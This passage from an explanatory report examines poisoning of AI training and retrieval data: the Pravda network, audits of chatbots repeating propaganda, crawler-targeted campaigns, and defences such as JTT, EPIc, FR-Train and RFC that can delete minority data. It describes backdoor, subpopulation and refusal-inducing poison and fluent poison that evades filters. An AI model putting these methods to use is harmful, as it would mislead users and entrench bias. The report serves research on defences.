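Microsoft's account leaves open whether Tay learned racism or only repeated it. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted a critical oversight, but PCWorld noted that he didn't say how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both parroted the phrases and added them to its vocabulary. Parroting requires no learning, so evidence of learning would be Tay using one user's phrase in a conversation with another user without being asked to repeat it.

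IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", but the rest of the sentence is about a more personalised experience, which could just mean that Tay remembered individual users. The article also quotes a complaint that Tay went from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours. Tay's tweets would change like that if it was learning, but also if more and more trolls were asking it to repeat things. Microsoft could settle the matter by searching its logs for racist replies to users who had typed nothing racist.

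Outsiders deliberately got Tay, a deployed chatbot, to produce racist output, and they may also have poisoned it through conversation. The incident provides no evidence about web pretraining.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The claim that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The project estimated that the sites publish at least 3.6 million articles a year, but they have very few readers; one of the English sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

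This is a reasonable guess about motive, but other explanations fit too. Automated republishing is cheap, and Viginum found that the sites use standard tricks to rank higher in search engines, which could also be meant to reach human readers. The people who run Kremlin campaigns also tend to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The most explicit statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan has his own fake news sites, and we can't tell from his talk what the Pravda network's operators want.

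The network became widely known through NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the sites had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

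Those links are evidence of retrieval. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025. NewsGuard published its audit about two weeks later, so no developer had time to train a model on that article and release it. NewsGuard wrote of "retrieved data" at the start of its report but later described the network as saturating training data. Meduza (2025), a Russian news site in exile, then said in its headline that the network had flooded training data.

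NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the threat. Four days after the audit, it launched a service to protect AI companies' models from foreign influence operations (NewsGuard, 2025).

### Why the audits disagree

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much lower figure weeks later. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 14 of those came from Google's Gemini. Greene and Shapiro describe a far larger study in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (December 2026), the preprint of a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They criticise earlier audits for using few questions, choosing them opaquely and ignoring variation between answers. Their system generates questions automatically,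 both from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | Type of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 45 | 450 | Neutral, leading and malicious, about false claims | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 | 416 | Five from NewsGuard, three on well-known claims, five on obscure ones | 5% supported the claim |
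| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 | Almost 90,000 | Generated from propaganda and news | Under 10% agreed with a Kremlin narrative |

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, an article about the study, Greene and Shapiro (2026) say that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because a small sample makes a result less certain but is as likely to make it too low as too high. NewsGuard also got 32% in a separate audit in 2024, so its high figures probably reflect its method rather than chance.

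The choice of prompts is one likely cause. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a user who wanted misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. These malicious prompts don't account for all the repetition, since four of the ten chatbots repeated the story about the effigy in answer to a neutral question. But they could account for most of it, because there were 150 of them and about 151 repeated claims. NewsGuard reported only the combined total, so readers can't work out how often an honest question got a false answer.

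How NewsGuard scores answers matters less. Alyukov and colleagues accuse it of confusing answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. This seems too harsh, because under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that identifies a claim as misinformation counts as a refutation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a warning to be careful does count as repetition. In the 2024 audit, NewsGuard reported 152 explicit repetitions and 29 with a disclaimer, out of 570 answers. Excluding the 29 would lower the repetition rate from 32% to 27%.

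The subject of the questions probably matters more. NewsGuard asks about specific invented events, such as a Ukrainian ban on Trump's social network, and a chatbot may find little about these except the original lie. Greene and Shapiro's questions cover the Kremlin's arguments and the news more broadly, on which there are many reliable sources. The rate they found was even lower for questions that didn't come from propaganda.

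Model improvements could explain part of the difference between 2025 and 2026, but not the gap between NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues, because both tested in the same spring. A July 2026 test helps to separate these causes. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots, without malicious prompts. The chatbots refuted about three quarters of the falsehoods. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures, but is still well above Greene and Shapiro's figure. NewsGuard's choice of claims therefore still produced a fairly high failure rate with newer models and no malicious prompts. Scoring NewsGuard's questions with Greene and Shapiro's system would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the claims.

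Greene and Shapiro's figure is the better guide for someone who asks an ordinary question about the war in Ukraine. NewsGuard's approach is more informative about the rarer user who wants to check a new rumour. Neither figure measures the effect of training, because both are based on finished answers, which may combine what the model learned with what it just looked up.

### Gaps that propaganda can fill

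Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the problem to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage. Of the 416 chatbot answers they examined, 34 mentioned Pravda sites, all in response to either NewsGuard's prompts or questions about obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories. No answer to the questions about widely debunked claims mentioned these sites. Only four of the 34 used Pravda to support a falsehood, although about ten others presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports".

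They argue that deliberate manipulation would have produced Pravda citations for all kinds of questions. But a manipulator's best targets would also be subjects with little competition, so the pattern fits both explanations. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, likewise sees no contradiction between their findings and NewsGuard's.

A data void can form overnight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video from October 20, 2026, that accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group. By the next morning, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's search summaries were repeating the accusation. This was far too soon for the accusation to have entered the models through pretraining, and it isn't clear that the group was targeting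 chatbots.

Paywalls can also create voids. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, points out in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that leading newspapers often charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free. Blocking has removed independent outlets from web corpora, and it may therefore have a similar effect on what chatbots retrieve.

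### Pravda pages in web archives

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched training data directly for propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the English Pravda site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab concludes that this will "almost certainly" skew future models. But developers filter the archive before training on it, and DFRLab's other results show that filtering can make a large difference.

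DFRLab gave the opening sentences of known articles to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, without chatbot training, and checked how the model continued them. It reproduced a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from the main site of Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The lab couldn't run the test on Pravda because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data.

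Some campaigns fail for technical reasons. Many sites in a pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so it saved empty pages.

The RT result is good evidence that Llama was trained on the article or a copy of it. It doesn't show that this made the model's answers more pro-Russian, since the model may have learned the rebuttals too. RT also published the article for human readers, so it is more like the Chinese state media that Waight and colleagues found in web corpora than like text planted for models.

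Propaganda could also enter training data through other sites that cite it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, almost 80% of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. A link by itself adds little to a training set, but the sentence it supports may repeat the Pravda site's claim on a site that developers trust.

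### Protesters and paid content

Some people openly try to damage AI models. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), people involved in AI development launched Poison Fountain in January 2026, a project that asks website owners to link to pages of deliberately wrong information for crawlers to collect. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that hopes to make future models less useful. These campaigns aim to degrade models' overall performance rather than to bias them against anyone, and the movement has not demonstrated an effect on any model's training.

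One Reddit group did change an AI system's answer, but apparently through retrieval rather than training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of the group, which has 46,000 followers, posted that Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after the vice president bit him. For a while, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed the claim that Trump was dead in its AI summary. Reddit has taken no action against the group, which it regards as satire.

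Intent is much better documented for some content commissioned by governments. *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article that draws on an investigation by *The Guardian*, describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a supposed think tank with no named staff. In nine days it published 124 reports on Israel and Gaza, totaling more than 560,000 words. Nearly every title was a question that someone might ask a chatbot. US registration documents show that Piro, the company behind the reports, was working for the Israeli government's advertising agency through an intermediary. The institute now acknowledges the connection on its website but says the sponsor doesn't choose topics or approve conclusions.

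Another contractor for Israel, Clock Tower X, built a network of ten websites. Its tasks under the contract include creating sites and content that can influence how GPT models word their answers. Common Crawl captured pages from the network 912 times in the first half of 2026, and Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited the sites in separate tests. Antipov found no proof that text from the Hanover Institute had entered any model's training data. ChatGPT found some of the institute's reports through web search, but warned users about the dispute over their origin.

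Antipov distinguishes this from classic poisoning, in which an attacker inserts examples directly into a training set. That definition would exclude almost everything an outsider can do to web data. Publishing pages in the hope that they enter a training set is attempted poisoning, regardless of who pays for it. Publishing them only so that a chatbot finds them in a search is closer to what Euronews (2026) calls generative engine optimisation, a marketing practice companies use to influence the sources that AI models draw on. The Clock Tower X contract is compatible with either aim.

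### What would prove poisoning in training

To prove that someone poisoned a deployed model, an outsider needs several kinds of evidence, most of which only the developer has:

| What needs proof | Evidence that would settle it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher meant to influence training | Contracts or internal instructions | The publisher, sometimes a public register |
| The text was in the training set | The final list of documents, with addresses and crawl dates | The developer, unless the dataset is public |
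| The text changed the model | A comparison model trained without it | Usually nobody, until the developer trains one |
| A particular answer came from training | The answer with web access off, and a log of the pages retrieved | Anyone with a downloadable model, otherwise the developer |

Outsiders can often rule out training as the source of a false claim, as with the video about Talarico, because a model can't have learned about an event that happened after its training ended. Confirming that training was the source is harder. Euronews reported that Mistral Small 3.2, a French model, supported a false claim about President Zelensky and cryptocurrency mining and cited a pro-Kremlin source. Anyone can download this model and ask it the same question without web access. If it still endorsed the claim, it might have learned the claim in training, or it might be agreeing with whatever the question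 suggests. Researchers could check by asking about similar claims they had just invented. If the model endorsed those equally often, its endorsement of the original claim would not be evidence of poisoning.

Even a claim that clearly came from training is hard to trace to one publisher. The Pravda network republishes other people's material, so its stories also appear on the sites it copies. Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, notes that Russian stories about Zelensky's supposed corruption reached prominent Republicans, including JD Vance. A model could have learned such a story from news reports about the politicians who repeated it, so removing every Pravda page from the training data might have no effect.

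Developers could test this by taking a copy of the model from before the suspect text entered training, continuing its training with and without that text, and comparing the two versions. This would take much less computation than repeating all of pretraining. They could also record what each filter removed and which pages a chatbot retrieved for each answer. Without such records, evidence can disappear. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which its search summaries had failed, the search engine no longer produced summaries for them.

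### Demographic bias

There is no confirmed public case of someone planting demographic bias in a deployed model through web pretraining data. Tay's output was openly racist but came from conversations with users. The Pravda network and the Israeli contractors publish on the open web, but their known effects on chatbots are false claims and citations about politics, which mostly enter through retrieval.

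A researcher told Fortune (2025) that an attacker could train a model to be less helpful to people who speak a particular language or whose questions reveal their culture. The researcher added that poor help would be harder to detect than outright refusal.

The audits of chatbots described above would probably miss such an attack, because they check claims about wars and politicians, not how chatbots treat different groups of users. In a separate audit with the University of Pennsylvania, Greene and Shapiro compared AI models' answers in English and Spanish to questions about voter eligibility and how to vote in the 2026 US election. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. There is no reason to suspect an attacker, since a shortage of Spanish text about local voting rules could easily explain the gap, but misleading pages planted in Spanish could have produced the same result.

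## Tests of defences: removing poison and keeping minority data

If someone planted misleading Spanish pages about how to vote, a developer would want to filter them out. But genuine Spanish pages on the subject are also scarce, and a filter that removed those by mistake would make the model even worse at answering Spanish speakers.

Many defences assume that poison is unusual or hard for the model to learn, and delete examples that fit this description. This can easily remove genuine data from minority groups, which often fit it too because the model sees few examples like them. Group robustness methods instead assume that hard-to-learn examples come from minority groups and give them more weight, which helps when examples have no group labels.

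Some defences avoid this problem because they don't involve judging the content of the data. One example is comparing a downloaded picture with its published hash, but this can't detect poisoning that happened before the dataset's publisher first collected the page.

### When extra weight goes to poison

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested both kinds of method on two standard image datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so a model can do well by using the background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the images. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of faces, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. The smallest group is blond men, at 0.9%. These groups are minorities only in the sense that they are rare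 in the data.

The team tried two group robustness methods. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model that is restrained from memorising rare examples, and flags every training picture that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which each flagged picture counts 100 times for birds and 50 times for faces. GEORGE instead clusters the pictures in each class by the first model's internal representations, and gives more weight to the small clusters.

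Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used three attacks. The backdoor attack put a white square on some pictures and gave them the wrong label. The subpopulation attack, from Jagielski and colleagues, added wrongly labelled pictures to damage accuracy on one group. Gradient matching made small changes to correctly labelled pictures so that the model would misclassify a few chosen targets. Poison made up 2% of the data in the subpopulation attack and 1% in the others.

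The researchers ran each method in three ways to isolate the effect of the extra weight. In the standard case, they ran it as designed. In the ideal case, they removed all poison from the flagged set, so poisoned pictures stayed in the data but counted only once. In the worst case, they added all the poison to the flagged set.

| Data, method and attack | Flagged: poison / smallest group / large groups | Attack success: ideal / standard / worst |
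|---|---|---|
| Birds, JTT, backdoor | 98.5% / 94.6% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 20.4% / 20.9% |
| Birds, JTT, subpopulation | 98.2% / 94.6% / 4.8% | 0.8% / 31.4% / 24.0% |
| Birds, JTT, gradient matching | 100% / 96.2% / 5.4% | 13.3% / 20.0% / 20.0% |
| Faces, JTT, backdoor | 99.9% / 96.7% / 9.8% | 0.3% / 97.7% / 97.7% |
| Birds, GEORGE, backdoor | 98.5% / 93.4% / 12.5% | 0.4% / 15.8% / 16.5% |

Both methods found nearly all of the smallest group, as intended, but found an even larger share of the poison. The standard case was therefore usually about as bad as the worst one. The result for gradient matching is weak evidence, because the attack had only five targets in each of three runs, so the difference between 13.3% and 20% is one picture out of 15.

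The jump from 0.3% to 97.7% on faces overstates the risk of using JTT, because the ideal case has less poison than a developer would face without JTT. JTT also flagged almost a tenth of the large groups, so the ideal case gives extra weight to many clean pictures and dilutes the poison. If each flagged picture counts 50 times, poison makes up about 0.16% of the data in the ideal case and about 7.5% in the standard case, compared with 1% without JTT.

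For the subpopulation attack on faces, the team did compare JTT with ordinary training:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success: ordinary → JTT | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary → JTT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% → 1.7% | 43% → 82% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% → 6.3% | 41% → 83% |
| 1% | 0.1% → 14.1% | 45% → 78% |
| 2% | 0.3% → 46.8% | 46% → 48% |

JTT was clearly worth using at low poisoning rates, where it nearly doubled worst-group accuracy and the attack had little effect. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack removed almost all of that benefit.

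Giving flagged pictures less weight did not solve the problem. Using 20 copies of each flagged picture instead of 100 raised the backdoor's success rate on birds from 20% to 67%, which surprised the researchers. The attacker also did not need to know which groups were in the data. When the poison came from random pictures in one class of faces, the backdoor still worked in 91% to 97% of cases. However, it failed almost completely when the attacker made the poison from pictures of blond men, the group that the model already classified least accurately.

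### What the theorem rules out

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a theorem about methods that identify minority examples by their loss, which is high when the model gives an example's given label a low probability. The theorem covers a task where each example has one of two labels and one of two attributes, such as a land or water background. The attacker flips the labels of examples from the group that the model handles best.

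Suppose the model gives the correct label an average probability of 95% in that group. The two probabilities for each example add up to 100%, so the flipped labels get an average probability μ_p of 5%. If the correct labels in a genuine minority group get an average probability μ_c of 30%, the poison looks harder than the minority.

The proof works only if μ_p is lower than μ_c for every genuine group. The paper derives this from the assumption that the best group's average is higher than the average for any set of flipped labels. The derivation only rearranges the assumption, so the argument depends on whether the assumption is realistic. The researchers argue that it is, because an attacker can add only a few examples, too few for the model to learn the false labels well.

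The theorem also assumes that the probabilities for a poisoned and a genuine example are independent and have the same standard deviation, σ. For any ε between 0 and 1, if

σ ≤ √(1/√(1−ε) − 1) · (μ_c − μ_p)/2

then a poisoned example has a higher loss than a genuine one with probability greater than 1 − ε.

The proof uses the midpoint between the two averages, which is 17.5% in the example. If the poisoned example falls below the midpoint and the genuine one above it, the poisoned one has the higher loss. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a variable is far from its average in one direction, gives a minimum probability for each of these events. The events are independent, so the probability of both is the product of their probabilities, and the condition on σ makes this product at least 1 − ε.

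This condition is strict. In the example, σ could be at most about 3 percentage points for the poison to look harder 90% of the time. A model's confidence usually varies much more than that within a group it often misclassifies, although the strong restraint on JTT's first model makes its outputs less extreme.

The theorem doesn't apply to gradient matching, where the labels are correct, or to poison that the model learns easily, for example because many copies share the same conspicuous trigger. It doesn't strictly cover the backdoor attack either, since that attack adds a white square to the picture as well as changing the label. Of the three attacks in the experiments, only the subpopulation attack closely matches the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also doesn't apply to pretraining a language model on ordinary text, because there are no class labels to flip.

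The theorem shows that a method giving extra weight to every example above some level of loss will include the poison. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it doesn't prove that loss can never separate poison from minority data. If the theorem's conditions held and the poison reliably had the highest loss, a developer could delete the examples with the highest loss and give extra weight to those just below them. But the developer doesn't know where to draw the line between the two groups, or whether the dataset contains any poison. In a clean dataset, the examples with the highest loss would be genuine, and many would come from minority groups.

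### When a defence deletes the minority

EPIc, the main defence in the study, repeatedly deletes training examples whose gradients (how each example would change the model) are unlike those of any others. In the experiments, it eventually removed almost all the poison, but it also removed most of the smallest group at a similar rate.

The three cases have a different meaning here. In the ideal case, the researchers stopped EPIc from deleting any minority pictures. In the worst case, they made it delete them as early as possible. On a random tenth of the face dataset, with a backdoor attack, the results were:

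| Case | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 54.8% | 93.9% | 0.3% |
| Standard | 40.5% | 94.0% | 0.1% |
| Worst | 34.8% | 93.7% | 0.0% |

Overall accuracy barely moved, as in the earlier loan example, because blond men make up so few of the pictures.

On birds, EPIc lowered worst-group accuracy by 3 to 7 points, depending on the attack. The 14-point loss on faces is the largest that EPIc caused, and it depends heavily on the size of the dataset:

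| Share of the face dataset | Worst-group accuracy: ideal → standard | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% → 40.5% | 14.3 points |
| 20% | 52.3% → 43.1% | 9.2 points |
| 50% | 50.3% → 46.4% | 3.9 points |
| 100% | 45.9% → 43.6% | 2.3 points |

On the full dataset, the gap is smaller than the variation between the three runs, so it could be zero, although Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues describe it as persistent. The smallest sample contains roughly 150 blond men, and the full dataset contains ten times as many, in the same proportion. One possible explanation is that examples look isolated when there are few of them, whatever their share of the data. If so, the gap may be smaller in web-scale datasets, where even a tiny group may have thousands of examples, but nobody has tested EPIc at that scale.

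EPIc was running in both cases, so the fall from 54.8% to 40.5% also does not show how a defended model compares with an undefended one. An undefended model might not have needed the protection, since ordinary training without any defence held the subpopulation attack on faces to 0.3%. Against gradient matching on birds, attack success was 13.3% in all three cases, so deleting minority pictures gave no extra protection.

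The problem also arises outside EPIc, in collaborative (or federated) learning. There, the organiser can combine participants' proposed changes to the shared model in ways that limit a dishonest participant's influence. One rule takes the median of the proposed values for each parameter, so it tends to discard anything that only a few participants' data would teach. Compared with plain averaging, this rule lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points and left overall accuracy unchanged. Other rules lowered worst-group accuracy by 43 to 55 points, but they also lowered overall accuracy by 11 to 19 points, which a developer would notice.

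### Combining the two methods

An obvious remedy is to find the poison first and then help the minority. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried this on bird pictures with the backdoor attack. They used EPIc to list suspected poison, then ran JTT without giving extra weight to any picture on the list.

The result depended on how long EPIc ran. Stopping it early left much of the poison off the list, so JTT multiplied that poison. Stopping it late caught the poison but also listed most of the images of waterbirds on land, so JTT could no longer improve accuracy on them. Reducing attack success to below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. When the list contained all the poison and nothing else, JTT achieved an attack success rate below 1% and worst-group accuracy above 80%. Removing poison and keeping minority data are therefore compatible in principle, and the defence failed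 because EPIc could not tell the two apart.

This test covered only one combination of two methods against one attack, so it doesn't show that every combination would fail. The other proposed solutions all give the developer more information about either which group each example belongs to or what clean data look like.

### Training with a small clean dataset

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, handled poisoning and fairness in the same training process. FR-Train trains a classifier against two other models. One tries to guess each person's group from the classifier's decision, and the classifier learns to make this impossible. The other receives two kinds of record, training records with the classifier's decisions and records from a clean validation set with their true labels, and tries to tell them apart. If poison has misled the classifier, its decisions won't match the pattern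 in the clean set, and the second model can detect the difference. Training minimises

L₁ + λ₁L₂ + λ₂L₃

where L₁ is the classifier's ordinary loss, L₂ measures how well the first opponent guesses the group, and L₃ how well the second spots the training records. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ to emphasise fairness or protection from poison. FR-Train also gives more weight to training records that the second opponent mistakes for clean ones.

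Roh and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data by flipping the labels in one group that would most reduce accuracy. They measured fairness by the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, which is also used in the four-fifths rule. On the Adult census table, FR-Train had a ratio of 0.83 on clean data and 0.85 on poisoned data, while its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.9%. Adversarial debiasing, another fairness method, had a ratio of 0.76 and an accuracy of 56.3% on the same poisoned data.

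Reducing the influence of suspected poison before training for fairness was less reliable. The team did this with a separate method that uses the clean set to weight each record. On COMPAS, adding this step to one fairness method lowered the ratio from 0.79 to 0.56. On Adult, another combination brought the ratio back up to 0.83, but accuracy was only 64.7%.

FR-Train's advantage on COMPAS is doubtful. Averaged over ten runs, it had a ratio of 0.83 and an accuracy of 65.3%. Label bias correction, a fairness method with no defence against poisoning, scored 0.84 and 67.1% on the same poisoned data. The flipped labels had barely affected that method, so there was little damage for FR-Train to repair.

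The method also needs each person's group membership and a clean validation set, which was 5% of the size of the training data in these tests. A set of 0.1% was too small and did harm unless the developer reduced λ₂. To show that a clean set is affordable, the researchers paid crowdworkers 3 cents per answer to judge, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend, and averaged up to 11 answers about each person being judged. This keeps an attacker's labels out, but the workers may share common prejudices about who commits crimes, and FR-Train would use the resulting labels as if they were correct. On COMPAS, the ratio was 0.85 with the crowd's labels and 0.90 with the real outcomes.

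### Looking for outliers within each group

A filter that compares everyone with the whole dataset will find small groups suspicious. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks*, proposed comparing people only with others who have the same group and the same label. Their method, Robust Fair Classification (RFC), works as follows:

1. Split the training data by group and label, for example into high-earning women, low-earning women, high-earning men and low-earning men.
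2. In each part, find the direction in which the records vary most. Poisoned records that lie far from the genuine ones will stretch the data in their direction.
3. At each end of that direction, mark the most extreme tenth of the records on that side as possible poison.
4. Retrain the classifier without each marked set in turn, and score it for accuracy and fairness on a clean validation set.
5. Permanently delete the set whose removal gave the best score, and repeat.

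The approach can also catch poison that other filters miss. A fake record of a high-earning woman might resemble the average high earner, who is a man, and so look normal in the dataset as a whole, but it would stand out among genuine records of high-earning women.

Xu and colleagues designed an attack of this kind and tested RFC on Adult, with one fake record for roughly every seven genuine ones. They also retested FR-Train and SEVER, a defence that looks for records with unusual gradients across the whole dataset. The gap below is the difference between women and men in the share of high earners whom the classifier correctly identifies:

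| Defence | No attack: accuracy / gap | Fake women: accuracy / gap | Fake men: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% / 4 points | 68.6% / 5 points | 77.5% / 22 points |
| SEVER | 81.2% / 4 points | 76.5% / 5 points | 75.5% / 9 points |
| FR-Train | 80.5% / 5 points | 72.2% / 4 points | 76.4% / 7 points |
| RFC | 81.1% / 4 points | 80.0% / 4 points | 79.5% / 5 points |

RFC kept both accuracy and fairness close to their original levels. FR-Train mostly preserved fairness but lost accuracy, probably because these attackers invented whole records, while the attack in FR-Train's original tests only flipped labels.

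The results on COMPAS are less impressive. RFC missed Xu and colleagues' fairness target in 7 of 14 attacks, though never by more than 2 points. Against four of the 14, the model with no defence was slightly fairer than the model with RFC. Xu and colleagues still write that only RFC consistently preserved accuracy and fairness on COMPAS.

The COMPAS data also covered Hispanic defendants, but the researchers added poison only to the data for white and Black defendants because there were far fewer Hispanic defendants. This omission matters most for small groups, because RFC has to learn what is normal in each group from data that may be poisoned, and this is hardest when the group is small.

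Their theorem shows why. It assumes that the genuine records in one part of the data follow a bell-shaped distribution and outnumber the poison there by K to 1. Poisoned records get higher suspicion scores on average if their centre lies more than γ standard deviations from the genuine centre, where

γ² > (K + 1)² / (K − 1)

With five genuine records for every fake, γ must exceed 3. As K approaches 1, the required distance grows without limit, and if the fakes outnumber the genuine records, there is no guarantee. In the earlier loan example, 1,000 fakes would have outnumbered the genuine members of any group below 1% of the population, and the genuine members might then have looked like the outliers.

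RFC needs group labels and a clean validation set, and Xu and colleagues tested it only with linear models. They suggest that other ways of detecting outliers could extend it to neural networks, but leave this for future work.

### Balanced reference sets

Some newer defences collect a small reference set of clean examples, typically 10 to 1,000, and delete training data that differ from it. A set of 1,000 faces drawn at random from the data would include about nine blond men, and a set of 100 might include none. The defence would then have little basis for recognising blond men as normal.

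Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest balancing the reference set so that every group is well represented. Unlike JTT or RFC, this defence would need group labels only for the reference examples, not for every training example. That makes it the most practical of the three proposals for large datasets, but nobody has reported a test. The researchers warn that it is hard to guarantee that the reference set is free of poison, or to collect enough labelled minority examples to represent a group's variety.

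For web data, the developer would also have to decide which groups to include in the reference set. A set balanced by gender and race could still lack speakers of a small dialect, and the defence might delete their text because it differs from the text in the set.

### Filters for language models

The problem is different for language models, because much of the poison that matters for bias is neither rare in style nor hard to learn. The studies of group robustness provide little evidence about this case. In one test that appears to involve text, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that a group robustness method called AFR raised attack success from 5% to 14% at 1% poison. They identify the data as MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, in their discussion, but as CelebA in the table's caption.

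One popular filter discards text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers planted in fine-tuning data had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for ordinary answers, so a perplexity filter would tend to delete the ordinary answers first.

Filtering by loss can fail in the same way. Wan and colleagues removed half of their poison by deleting the 6% of examples with the highest loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* applied the same idea to poison that teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. This is probably because chatbots have already learned to refuse in safety training, so a few more refusals are easy to learn.

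*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three detectors of unusual text and a language model that rated the quality of each example. Most configurations found no poison. The poison was designed to extract private data, not to cause bias, but it also consisted of plausible requests and answers.

Quality filters can catch some poison. Bouaziz and colleagues used artificial texts to plant a hidden behaviour, and a standard quality classifier marked all of these texts as low quality. The researchers had not tried to disguise them. An attacker who wants a model to describe a minority with contempt can write fluent articles, which a quality classifier may not flag.

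Fluent poison isn't hard for a language model to learn, so a method that gives extra weight to hard examples may not amplify it much. But a filter that deletes unusual text could remove genuine writing by a minority group and still leave the poison in place. That would be worse than the trade-off in the image experiments, where the developer at least got rid of the poison. No published test seems to have measured both effects on the same language model.

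*TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for the training data of models that combine pictures and text, warns that removing more data from some sources than others could change the make-up of what remains. It therefore reports how much clean data the filter deletes, including in tests on collections with no poison. This is good practice, but a single rate for all clean data isn't enough to protect small groups. In a dataset of a million examples, a filter that deletes 2% of the clean data could delete every example of a group with 10,000.

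### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on bias in data and on poisoning. Both apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it was trained on web data, but a recruitment tool built on the same model can be.

Article 10, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes a further requirement that datasets be "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors".

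Article 15 covers accuracy and security. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the technical solutions for a high-risk system must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. The article names data poisoning as one of the threats.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation signed in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

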